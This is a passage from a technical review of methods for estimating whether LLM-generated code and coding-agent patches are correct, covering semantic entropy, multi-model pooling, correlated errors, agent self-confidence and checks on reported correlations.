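The ages example shows the problem without any change to the programs. Suppose the person who wrote the request had meant "60 or more" instead of "greater than 60". The ten programs and their outputs stay the same, so every uncertainty score stays the same too:

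| | "Greater than 60" is right | "60 or more" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over groups | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| Incoherence | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Share of programs that are wrong | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Error rate on the five inputs | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Largest group | Correct | Wrong |
| DSDE of a correct program | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| DSDE of a program from the other large group | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The bound holds in both columns. But in the second column, a user who picks a program from the largest group gets an incorrect program, and DSDE gives the correct programs a higher uncertainty score than the six incorrect programs in group A.

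The ambiguity is clearest for tasks with a yes-or-no answer. If a share $e$ of the programs is wrong on an input, two random programs disagree on it with probability $2e(1-e)$. This probability is 0.18 whether 10% or 90% of the programs are wrong. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the samples or an assumption that the majority is usually right.

### Pooling samples from several models

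A second model might not share the first one's mistake. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, therefore sample programs from several models, group them all by their outputs and compute one entropy for the whole set. They call the result Ensemble Semantic Entropy. With $p_\ell(c)$ the share of model $\ell$'s programs in group $c$ and $L$ the number of models, it is

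$$\bar p(c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p_\ell(c), \qquad H_{\mathrm{ESE}} = -\sum_c \bar p(c) \ln \bar p(c)$$

The pooled entropy equals the average entropy of the individual models plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the models' distributions over the groups differ. Suppose one model always counts ages greater than 60 and another always counts ages of 60 or more. Each model has an entropy of 0, but the pooled entropy is 0.69, all of it from the divergence. If both models instead make the same mistake in every sample, the pooled entropy is 0.

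Wei and colleagues measured how often programs repeat the same mistake, using easy LiveCodeBench problems on which at least three of six programs were wrong. When all six programs came from GLM4-9B, at least five shared the same wrong behaviour on 31% of such problems. The figure was 49% for Qwen3-8B, but it fell to 6% when three programs came from each model.

Part of that drop comes from the problem selection. The mixed sets include problems that one model always solves and the other always fails. Only three of the six programs for such a problem are wrong, so five can't share a mistake. The pooled entropy is high on these problems, even though half of the programs are correct.

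The main experiment used 12 programs per problem, either all from one model or six from each of two models. The table gives the Pearson correlation between entropy and the average share of hidden tests that the programs passed. A more negative value means that entropy tracks correctness better.

| Pair of models | First model alone | Second model alone | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B | −0.674 | −0.737 | −0.740 |
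| gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.596 | −0.668 | −0.712 |
| Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B | −0.686 | −0.674 | −0.704 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-8B | −0.668 | −0.674 | −0.699 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | −0.669 | −0.596 | −0.675 |
| Qwen3-Coder-485B and gpt-oss-120B | −0.630 | −0.669 | −0.664 |

Wei and colleagues mostly compare the pooled score with the first model in each pair, which makes the gains look larger. Adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B, for example, strengthens the correlation from −0.674 to −0.740, but GLM4-9B alone reaches −0.737. Pooling did clearly better than the better model of the pair in one case and slightly better in four, but slightly worse for the two largest models. These comparisons are approximate because each correlation covers a different set of programs.

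Pooling helped more when the score was used to decide which answers to accept. With the share of wrong programs accepted limited to 5%, using entropy from Qwen3-Coder-30B alone meant accepting 18% of the correct programs, and pooling raised that to 49%. The share rose from 40% to 72% for Qwen3-8B and from 41% to 60% for gpt-oss-20B.

The single-model results also contain indirect evidence of repeated mistakes. When the limit on the share of wrong programs accepted rose from 5% to 10%, the share of correct programs accepted almost exactly doubled for Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B. This would be expected if more than 10% of the wrong programs had an entropy of zero. No threshold could then separate those programs from correct ones with the same score, and the published figures would come from interpolation.

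The paper's headline 53% improvement in accuracy is relative. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the share of correct decisions to accept or reject a program rose from 41% to 63%. The published figures imply that about 70% of the programs were correct, so accepting every program would have been more accurate than either score, but it would also have let through every wrong one. The share of correct programs accepted at a fixed limit is therefore more informative.

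### Using disagreement to save compute

Wei and colleagues also use the pooled entropy to decide when a problem needs a larger model. The first stage of their system draws five programs each from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Coder-30B. The models can revise their programs after running the public tests that come with a contest problem, and only programs that pass these tests stay in the pool. With $\lambda$ the share that pass and $\hat u$ the pooled entropy of those programs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the system computes

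$$S = 0.5\,\lambda - 0.5\,\hat u$$

If $S$ is at least 0.3, the system returns a program from the largest group. Otherwise, it draws 15 programs from a stronger model. For example, if eight of ten programs pass the public tests and $\hat u$ is 0.1, the score is 0.35 and the system stops. If $\hat u$ is 0.3, the score is 0.25 and the system uses the stronger model.

With Qwen3-Coder-485B as the stronger model, the two-stage system solved 86.1% of the problems. A method called S\*, which drew 20 programs from the large model for every problem and revised them, solved 87.7%, but the two-stage system used 65% less compute. It stopped after the first stage on 70% of the problems, and 92% of the answers it returned there were correct.

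When the first stage used only Qwen3-Coder-30B, 87% of its answers were correct, and the whole system solved 81.8% of the problems. The second model therefore caught mistakes that one model's samples had missed. But the public tests mattered more. They include expected outputs, which makes them a partial oracle, and when the pass rate no longer counted toward the decision to stop, only 74% of the first-stage answers were correct. The savings may be much smaller on ordinary requests, which often come without tests.

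### Do different models make different mistakes?

Pooling several models' answers can reveal a mistake only if at least one model avoids it or makes a different one. The most direct measure of this is how often two models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this for multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

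Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even across companies. However, multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, some designed to be tempting. A program can be wrong in far more ways, so these percentages probably don't apply to code.

Evidence from code comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the system uses the majority's output. The method works best if the programs fail independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs written by 12 models fail independently, using 224 contest problems in five programming languages and keeping only programs that passed three basic tests.

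If two programs fail $F_1$ and $F_2$ of $T$ tests independently, they should share $F_1F_2/T$ failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail three of ten tests should share 0.9 failures. Nogueira and colleagues measured how many standard deviations the actual overlap was above this expectation. In the example, two shared failures would be 1.6 standard deviations above it, and three would be 3.0. Averaged over all pairs, the overlap was 2.0 standard deviations above expectation on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

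They also simulated majority votes. A single program passed all of a problem's tests 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a vote of three programs and 91% for a vote of five. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from different models, and 24% when they came from the same model. Changing the prompt for a single model made little difference, so using different models is a better source of variety.

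These results overstate the problem for uncertainty scores in two ways. Some tests are harder than others, so even unrelated programs will tend to fail the same ones. Two programs can also fail the same test with different outputs, which this study counts as a shared failure, but a disagreement score would detect the difference.

The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 254 programs used a method that was too slow for large inputs, and 209 of them came from four models. The strongest models never made this mistake. More generally, stronger models' failures were more distinctive than weaker models' failures in this study, whereas Kim and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions. The difference may come from the kind of task, the choice of models or the way each study measured similarity.

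*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs' failures were far from independent. The new study used 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. 48 of the resulting programs passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

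At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with 115 inputs expected if failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle. Programs from different agents and in different languages made this mistake and failed on exactly the same inputs.

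Voting still helped on average, reducing the mean number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Without one program that had 10,469 failures, the single-program mean would have been 173. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because two programs with the circle mistake outvoted the third.

Disagreement is more robust than voting here. The published figures suggest that about 18 of the 48 programs shared the circle mistake. If so, 31% of groups of three would have a wrong majority, but in only 5% would all three programs share the mistake. In the other 26%, the vote gives the wrong answer, but the programs disagree, so a disagreement score could warn the user.

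That warning appears only if at least one test input reveals the difference. The circle mistake affected only 419 of the million random inputs, so 1,000 random inputs would have missed it about two-thirds of the time. A few inputs with long, flat triangles and suitable circle sizes would have exposed it much sooner.

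## Database queries, larger programs and coding agents

Nearly all the results so far concern short functions with one correct output for each input. Other requests are harder to score, such as a query on a private database, a program that draws random numbers, or a change to several files in a software project's repository.

### Database queries

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. The 270 SQL problems in the study by Bouchard and colleagues range from single-table queries to queries that join several tables. A query counted as correct if its output matched that of a reference query. Every model solved fewer than half of the problems. The table gives the AUROC of five signals.

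| Model | Problems solved | Length-normalised probability | Minimum token negentropy | P(True) | Functional equivalence rate | Functional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 24% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Gemini Flash | 45% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
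| Gemini Pro | 45% | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

For the two most accurate models, average token probability was nearly useless for telling correct queries from incorrect ones. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's rigid syntax makes most tokens predictable in both cases. The least certain position was still somewhat informative, as the minimum token negentropy column shows.

Scores from the equivalence judge had the highest AUROC for three of the five models. P(True) had an AUROC 0.04 higher for GPT-4o and about the same for Gemini Flash-Lite. The 0.04 difference could be chance, because an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03 with 270 problems. Weighting queries by token probability lowered the AUROC of functional entropy for GPT-4o from 0.78 to 0.62, although it had made little difference on Java.

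The entailment model's non-contradiction score, at 0.67 to 0.79, did about as well as the judge's equivalence rate. Bouchard and colleagues think this is because a query such as `SELECT height, weight FROM mytable` reads almost like English.

The judge often separated queries that belonged together. Among correct queries, 45% of Gemini Pro's and 42% of GPT-4o-mini's fell outside the largest group of correct queries for their problem. As on Python, these figures are upper bounds, because some of the separated queries may differ on other data. For example, both of these count the people older than 60:

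```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM people WHERE age > 60;
SELECT SUM(CASE WHEN age > 60 THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) FROM people;
```

On an empty table, the first returns 0 and the second returns NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value. A judge that separates them is strictly right, though few users would care. But the judge separates correct SQL answers much more often than correct Python answers, so a threshold chosen on Python could withhold many correct queries.

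GPT-4o-mini has the highest AUROC in the table, 0.84, but the fewest correct answers. It solved about 57 problems and failed 213. If the scores of its correct and wrong queries followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that keeps 70% of the correct queries would also keep 19% of the wrong ones. That would leave 40 of each, so a user would still have to check every query. Under the same assumption, keeping 70% of Gemini Pro's correct queries would leave 85 correct and 50 wrong, even though its AUROC is only 0.75. This is possible because AUROC measures only how the answers are ranked, not how many are correct. Bouchard and colleagues therefore recommend replacing a model that is usually wrong instead of filtering its answers.

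### Tasks with many valid outputs

Exact grouping by execution signature assumes that correct programs return the same value. Suppose a task asks for three different names drawn at random from a long list. Even a single correct program will almost always return different names if it runs twice, and ten correct programs will almost always return ten different results. Each program then forms its own group, and the entropy reaches its maximum of 2.30. Graded distance doesn't help, because every pair of programs differs on every input.

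Side effects, which are changes a program makes apart from returning a value, can cause the opposite error. If ten programs each write a report to a file and return nothing, their return values match even when the files differ.

BigCodeBench has tasks of both kinds, so He and colleagues instead grouped programs that satisfied the same conditions of the specification. To find inputs that test these conditions, they used whitebox fuzzing, which analyses a program's code to work out which inputs reach a particular part of it.

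For the random names, the conditions might be that the result contains three names, all different and all from the list. Suppose eight programs draw correctly and two can pick the same name again. On a list of exactly three names, each faulty program repeats a name in 78% of runs. Once both have repeated a name, the programs form groups of eight and two, and the entropy is 0.50 instead of 2.30.

Such conditions are a partial oracle, because a program that repeats a name is wrong even if all ten programs do so. Anyone whose conditions are precise enough to group programs should therefore also use them as tests.

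With GPT-4o-mini, DSDE had an AUROC of 0.668 on BigCodeBench and 0.844 on LiveCodeBench, while SDE had 0.664 and 0.826. The Spearman correlation between DSDE and the share of tests passed was also weaker on BigCodeBench, at −0.34 compared with −0.62 on LiveCodeBench. He et al. give no BigCodeBench results for exact matching or competing methods, so it is unclear how much the new grouping helped there.

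They describe the experiment as the first repository-scale test of this kind of score and say that the tasks include dependencies between files. That description is doubtful, because the benchmark's tasks ask for individual functions that use existing libraries, and the title of its paper refers to "diverse function calls and complex instructions". The result is better evidence about functions that rely heavily on libraries than about changes to a repository. The single repository class that Ren and colleagues examined is only an illustration.

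### Why patches are harder to compare

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop, using the results of each step to choose the next. Its final output is a patch, a set of changes to a repository. SWE-bench and related benchmarks use issues, which are real bug reports and feature requests from software projects. A patch resolves an issue if the patched code passes tests that the original code failed, without breaking what worked before.

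*Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) points out that substantively different patches can pass the same tests. Two good patches may change different files, so comparing their text would count valid alternatives as disagreement. Comparing their behaviour requires a working copy of the project for each patch and inputs that reach the changed code.

Runs of the same agent often end differently. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports five runs of an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini on 50 issues from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The average run resolved 54% of the issues, while 70% had at least one successful run, so at least ten issues must have had both successes and failures. The benchmark's tests showed which runs had succeeded, but a user would have to work that out without them.

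### Agents' estimates of their own success

The alternative that takes the least computation is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 issues from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. A second agent based on the same model, which could read files but not run code, estimated the chance of success. In the first version, it made its estimate before the attempt, using the issue and the repository. In the second, it made its estimate after the attempt and could also see the patch. In the third, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

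The table gives the AUROC, with the average estimate in parentheses.

| Model | Issues resolved | Before the attempt | After the attempt | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 (70%) | 0.58 (73%) | 0.55 (61%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 (99%) | 0.51 (77%) | 0.57 (62%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 (64%) | 0.55 (61%) | 0.64 (47%) |

Every average estimate was far too high, and none of the methods ranked the patches well. Kaddour and colleagues emphasise that estimates made before the attempt were better for all three models, even though they were based on less information. But the confidence intervals are wide (for Claude, 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and 0.42 to 0.67 after), so the order could easily be due to chance.

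Looking for bugs sometimes exposed a real fault. One patch, which failed, was meant to make a library catalogue return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer put its chance of success at 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and put the chance at 25%.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for successful and failed patches, so the estimates became less inflated but no more useful for distinguishing the two. Platt scaling gave a calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30. Every model and method in the study had negative skill by Brier score, so always predicting the model's average success rate would have been more accurate.

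Estimates made during the run were no more useful. As the work progressed, confidence fell on 71% of issues for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude, but it fell on successful runs too.

Using a different model as the reviewer does not remove the difficulty. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had three models judge patches from 35 agents on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The judges wrongly accepted failed patches more often on issues that few other agents had solved. The rate was 38 to 48 percentage points higher on issues that no other agent had solved than on issues that all the others had solved, or 20 to 24 points higher after adjusting for differences between agents and repositories.

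### Can faulty labels explain the weak results?

Benchmark tests sometimes give the wrong result. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three repair systems on SWE-bench Verified in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect.

Tests also reject good patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that SWE-bench Pro acknowledges this problem. It also cites an inspection of 300 SWE-bench Lite issues that found 10% of the descriptions lacked necessary information, such as a required name. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), which presents another benchmark, examines 371 cases where its judging agent disagreed with test scripts. Human reviewers sided with the agent in 98.6% of them, and excessive strictness was one of the scripts' main flaws. The sample contains only disagreements, so it doesn't show how often the scripts are wrong overall.

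Wrong labels pull AUROC towards 0.5. Let $\alpha$ be the share of "resolved" labels that are wrong, $\beta$ the share of "unresolved" labels that are wrong, and $A$ the AUROC with perfect labels. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, the measured value is

$$0.5 + (1-\alpha-\beta)(A-0.5)$$

With $\alpha = 0.078$ and $\beta = 0.10$, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.75. The best measured AUROC for estimates made after an ordinary review was 0.58, and perfect labels would raise it only to 0.60. Labelling errors of this size therefore can't explain why the agents' estimates were so uninformative.

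### Agreement at each step

*GRUET* (Liang, Hu and Zhang, 2026) measures agreement while the agent works. At every turn, the method has the model generate 14 alternatives to the reasoning and action it produced. An entailment model merges equivalent reasoning steps and an embedding model merges similar actions, which gives a graph of the different ways the model might have continued. The turn's uncertainty score rises with the number of branches and with the model's uncertainty about individual tokens. The score for the run is the average over all turns.

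They tested it on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite with two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma 4 models, the only four of the nine models that resolved any issues. The table shows the average AUROC for each family.

| Models | Benchmark | All turns | First turn only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Verified | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5 | Lite | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4 | Verified | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 | Lite | 0.75 | 0.58 |

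Across these and three simpler benchmarks, the method averaged 0.75, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy, 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.50 for P(True). Each baseline's score was also an average over all turns.

The full method requires about 560 extra generations for a typical SWE-bench run of around forty turns. Liang and colleagues suggest using only the first turn, which they say usually performs comparably, but this lowered AUROC by 0.13 to 0.18 on the two SWE-bench collections.

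The method's tests of agreement can also be wrong. Embeddings can miss small differences between edits, as they do between whole programs. Two sensible next steps, such as opening different relevant files, may count as disagreement even if both lead to the same patch.

How a method combines the scores from individual steps can matter more than the scores themselves. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment on simulated customer service in which one token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.725 with one way of combining the steps and 0.228, far below chance, with another.

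### Test results as evidence

Agents often run tests as they work, and those results are available without any extra sampling. Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, combine them with the model's own uncertainty. With $e_j$ the pieces of evidence from a run, the basic version computes

$$\log\frac{P(\text{success} \mid e)}{P(\text{failure} \mid e)} = \log\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} + \sum_j \log\frac{p(e_j \mid \text{success})}{p(e_j \mid \text{failure})}$$

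For example, suppose an agent resolves 40% of issues, and its own tests pass in 90% of the runs that resolve the issue and 60% of the runs that don't. If the tests pass, the chance that the issue is resolved rises only to 50%, because the tests often pass in unsuccessful runs too. If the tests fail, the chance drops to 14%.

The sum is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is known, and scores from neighbouring steps usually aren't. Vazhentsev and colleagues show that, under a Gaussian model, when every pair of $K$ scores has correlation $\rho$, treating the scores as independent overstates their evidence by a factor of $1+(K-1)\rho$. For forty steps and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 8.8. A more elaborate version of their method therefore rescales the evidence from earlier steps and treats the length of the run separately.

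The evaluation covered five models and 15 sets of tasks, including SWE-bench and four other coding benchmarks. On coding tasks, the basic version ranked outcomes best on average. It needs past runs with known outcomes to estimate the probabilities, but those estimates largely carried over to other models and coding benchmarks. For transfer between household planning and DeepSWE, a software benchmark, 10 to 15 labelled runs from the new setting were enough to beat the raw uncertainty scores.

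### Agreement among finished runs

None of these agent studies tests whether agreement among the finished patches from several runs predicts resolved issues. Such a test would be the closest equivalent of the methods for short functions. The nearest evidence comes from web research and exam questions, where final answers are much easier to compare.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, ran agents eight times on each question. They tested agreement between runs on two models, where discrete semantic entropy over the final answers had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84. Confidence stated at the last step of a single run had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.92 and did better than semantic entropy on four of the six combinations of model and question set. Across all five models, last-step confidence averaged 0.85. Halfway through a run, no signal averaged above 0.60, which the researchers attribute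 partly to agents switching lines of search.

Stated confidence was therefore useful for these questions, but it was nearly useless for patches in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, possibly because a research agent can find a page that confirms its answer, whereas the reviewers of patches could not run the code. The models and instructions also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether agreement among finished patches would work better than asking the agent how confident it is.

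## Checking a claimed correlation with correctness

Ren et al. report a Spearman correlation between uncertainty and correctness as strong as −0.987. He et al. report −0.65 at best, and Sharma and David report a Pearson correlation of −0.56. Ren et al.'s uncertainty score may be much better than the other two, but the gap could also come from what each study counted as correct and how it ran the comparison. Readers can often tell which explanation is right from the published numbers alone.

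### What counts as correct

Studies use at least four targets. The table applies them to the ages example, using the five probe inputs and their correct outputs as tests.

| Target | Value in the ages example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Served answer passes all tests | Yes for a program from A, no for B or C | Is this program right? |
| Share of tests the served answer passes | A 1, B 0.8, C 0.2 | How wrong is this program? |
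| Share of samples that pass all tests | 0.6 | How reliable is the model on this task? |
| Any sample passes all tests | Yes | Can the model solve this task at all? |

The entropy over groups is 0.898 in every row, so the same score can appear to predict one target well and another badly. Suppose 5 of 100 samples pass and the rest fail in many different ways. A high uncertainty score is then a useful warning about the served answer, which is wrong with probability 0.95. If the target is instead whether any sample passes, the same high score counts as a mistake, because five samples do.

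Ren and colleagues report correlations and AUROCs in one table, but the two measures use different targets. The correlations are with pass@1, while the AUROCs are for whether any of 100 samples passes. For GPT-4.1-mini on HumanEval, the wording score has a correlation of −0.41, so tasks with more varied wording tend to have lower pass@1. Its AUROC is 0.41, which is below chance, so the few tasks the model never solved tend to have less varied wording. Both can be true because the targets differ. For Qwen2.5 7B on the same benchmark, the execution score has a strong correlation of −0.87 but an AUROC of only 0.64.

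The cut-off for counting an answer as correct also matters. When Sharma and David tested a rule for withholding answers, they counted an answer as correct if it passed more than 90% of the tests. If one test in twenty contained an age of exactly 60, a program from group B would pass 95% of the tests and count as correct.

A correlation with correctness also depends on whether each data point is a task or a model. The correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 from Valentin and colleagues are across models. Across the tasks given to one model, the correlation between incoherence and error averaged 0.56 on MBPP and 0.69 on HumanEval. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular program needs the task-level correlations.

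### Is the figure possible?

A yes-or-no target limits how strong a Spearman correlation can be. Suppose $n$ tasks all have different uncertainty scores, and the served answer is correct on a share $p$ of them. The best possible score is higher for every failure than for every success. The successes have ranks 1 to $pn$, with a mean of about $pn/2$, and the failures have the remaining ranks, with a mean of about $pn + (1-p)n/2$. The two means differ by $n/2$.

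The standard deviation of the ranks is about $n/\sqrt{12}$ and that of the target is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With a two-valued target, Pearson's correlation equals the difference between the two means, times the target's standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the ranks. The strongest possible correlation is therefore

$$|\rho|_{\max} = \frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{n/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

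The rank correlation cannot reach 1 even if the score perfectly separates correct from incorrect answers, because the ranks are spread evenly while correctness has only two values. Its maximum is 0.87 if half of the answers are correct and 0.41 if 94% are. For an imperfect score with AUROC $A$, the correlation's size is $(2A-1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of correct answers, so a reader can check a reported correlation against a reported AUROC.

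Ren and colleagues describe their target as a binary indicator of whether the returned program passes all tests. The table compares their HumanEval results with the ceiling for a binary target.

| Model | pass@1 | Ceiling for a yes-or-no target | Reported correlation (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94% | 0.41 | 0.987 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% | 0.52 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 86% | 0.61 | 0.962 |
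| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 0.75 | 0.870 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 0.82 | 0.827 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 66% | 0.82 | 0.829 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.86 | 0.788 |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 0.83 | 0.695 |

Six of the eight correlations are above the ceiling. Across all four datasets, 18 of 32 are.

Ties in entropy alone don't explain the correlation of −0.987. If all 100 programs for a task agree on every input, the entropy is exactly zero, and this probably happens on many HumanEval tasks. Tied tasks share the same average rank, so the ranks can fit a two-valued target more closely, which makes the strongest possible correlation stronger. A pass rate of 94% means that about 154 of the 164 tasks pass. If all 154 had zero entropy and the ten failures did not, the correlation would be −0.999. If just one of the 154 had a higher entropy, the strongest possible value would be −0.956, and if instead one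 of the failures had zero entropy, it would be about −0.945. No arrangement gives −0.987, even if a few more or fewer tasks pass.

The other explanation is a graded target, such as the share of the 100 samples that pass. A correlation with such a target can come arbitrarily close to −1. The table supports this explanation, because its correlations get stronger as pass@1 rises toward 94%, while the strongest possible correlation with a yes-or-no target gets weaker. The paper mentions neither ties nor a graded target, so this explanation is an inference. The published code should show whether it is right.

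AUROC allows a similar check on small benchmarks. If one of 40 tasks is unsolved, AUROC compares it with each of the 39 solved tasks, so the result must be a multiple of 1/39, or of 1/78 if there are ties. For GPT-4.1-mini on QuixBugs, the wording, embedding and length scores have AUROCs of 0.744, 0.667 and 0.590, which are 29/39, 26/39 and 23/39. The execution score's AUROC of 0.742 is impossible with these counts, since the nearest multiples are 0.731 and 0.744. It may be an average over several runs. The discrepancy is too small to matter here, but a larger one would justify asking for the raw data.

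### When the score and the target use the same samples

If the target is the share of samples that pass, and the score comes from those same samples, part of the correlation is built in. Suppose the largest group is correct. Its share of the samples is then the pass rate, and a larger share also means a lower entropy. The following five tasks each have ten samples in at most two groups:

| Group sizes | Entropy | Pass rate if the largest group is correct |
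|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.6 |

The Spearman correlation is −1. If the smaller group is the correct one on the second task, the pass rate there drops to 0.1 and the correlation weakens to −0.4. If the largest group is wrong on every task, the correlation is +1. The data in this example can measure only how often the largest group is right.

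That would explain why the correlations in the previous table follow pass@1 so closely. When a model solves 94% of tasks, the largest group is nearly always right, so the correlation is almost bound to be close to −1. The result does show that confident mistakes are rare for this model on this benchmark, but it is weak evidence that the score would work on harder tasks, where the largest group is wrong more often.

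Chance can also inflate the correlation when entropy and pass rate are computed from the same samples. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on every task and always makes the same mistake when it fails. The tasks are equally difficult, so a score has no differences to predict. By luck, some sets of ten samples will still contain ten correct programs and others only six. Entropy falls as the pass rate rises, except in the 0.6% of cases where fewer than five programs are correct, so the correlation is close to −1. If the pass rate came from ten new samples, the correlation would be about zero.

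Researchers can avoid this problem by splitting the samples. With 100 programs per task, they can calculate the entropy from 50 and the pass rate from the other 50. This removes the effect of luck, so the remaining correlation reflects a real relationship between tasks. The correlations of 0.56 and 0.69 that Valentin and colleagues found across tasks need the same check, because they calculated incoherence and error from the same ten programs.

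Including the served answer among the samples is less of a concern, because the user has that program too, and a score such as DSDE is meant to measure how well the other samples agree with it.

### Did the score see the test inputs?

A score that never uses the expected outputs can still benefit from the benchmark's tests. The tests for the ages task would probably include someone aged exactly 60, to catch programs that use `>=`. A fuzzer that starts from those tests will often keep the 60 while it changes other values. The score then compares the programs on the kind of input that will decide whether they pass. An ordinary user doesn't have tests that target likely mistakes.

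He and colleagues measured the effect, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, by generating inputs from the parameter types instead of using the benchmark's inputs as seeds. The table gives the AUROC for both methods.

| Benchmark | SDE | DSDE |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.751 → 0.712 | 0.752 → 0.711 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.826 → 0.786 | 0.844 → 0.787 |
| HumanEval-X, Python | 0.751 → 0.705 | 0.757 → 0.704 |
| HumanEval-X, Java | 0.748 → 0.725 | 0.745 → 0.731 |
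| HumanEval-X, C++ | 0.796 → 0.709 | 0.804 → 0.723 |

They call the loss small, at most 0.087. But chance is 0.5, so the largest loss is 29% of SDE's original margin over chance on C++. On LiveCodeBench, DSDE still clearly leads HonestCoder, which runs no code and so needs no inputs, but the lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14.

Some of the loss may come from badly formatted inputs rather than from losing the tests' focus on likely mistakes. Benchmark inputs have the right format, whereas inputs built from types alone may crash every program. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Someone with no tests faces both, so the lower figures are the better forecast for them. Someone who can write two or three valid examples would probably do somewhat better.

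### Was the rival method run fairly?

A paper that introduces a new method usually reports that it beats older ones. It is worth checking whether the older methods did about as well in that paper as their definitions and original results suggest.

In the LiveCodeBench experiment by He and colleagues, incoherence did far worse than their own SDE:

| Model | SDE, AUROC | Incoherence, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
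| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.827 | 0.669 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.534 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.794 | 0.688 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.818 | 0.606 |

This is odd because the expected incoherence is exactly twice the SDE when every difference in outcome counts as 1. Doubling every score doesn't change their order, so the two measures should have the same AUROC. There are four places to look for an explanation.

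The taxonomy by He and colleagues defines incoherence as a yes-or-no comparison with the served answer's group, which doesn't match the original definition. If the experiment used the taxonomy's version, the score would be the share of samples outside that group. That score should also have done well, since what appears to be plain entropy over the same groups reached 0.82 for GPT-4o-mini.

Crashes are unlikely to explain the gap of 0.11 to 0.29. SDE gives two crashes of the same type a disagreement of 0.6 when the programs are in different groups, whereas incoherence would presumably count them as equal. But on average, only two to three inputs in ten ended abnormally. Fitting the crash values to each model barely changed AUROC, even though the fitted value for two identical errors ranged from 0.25 to 0.90.

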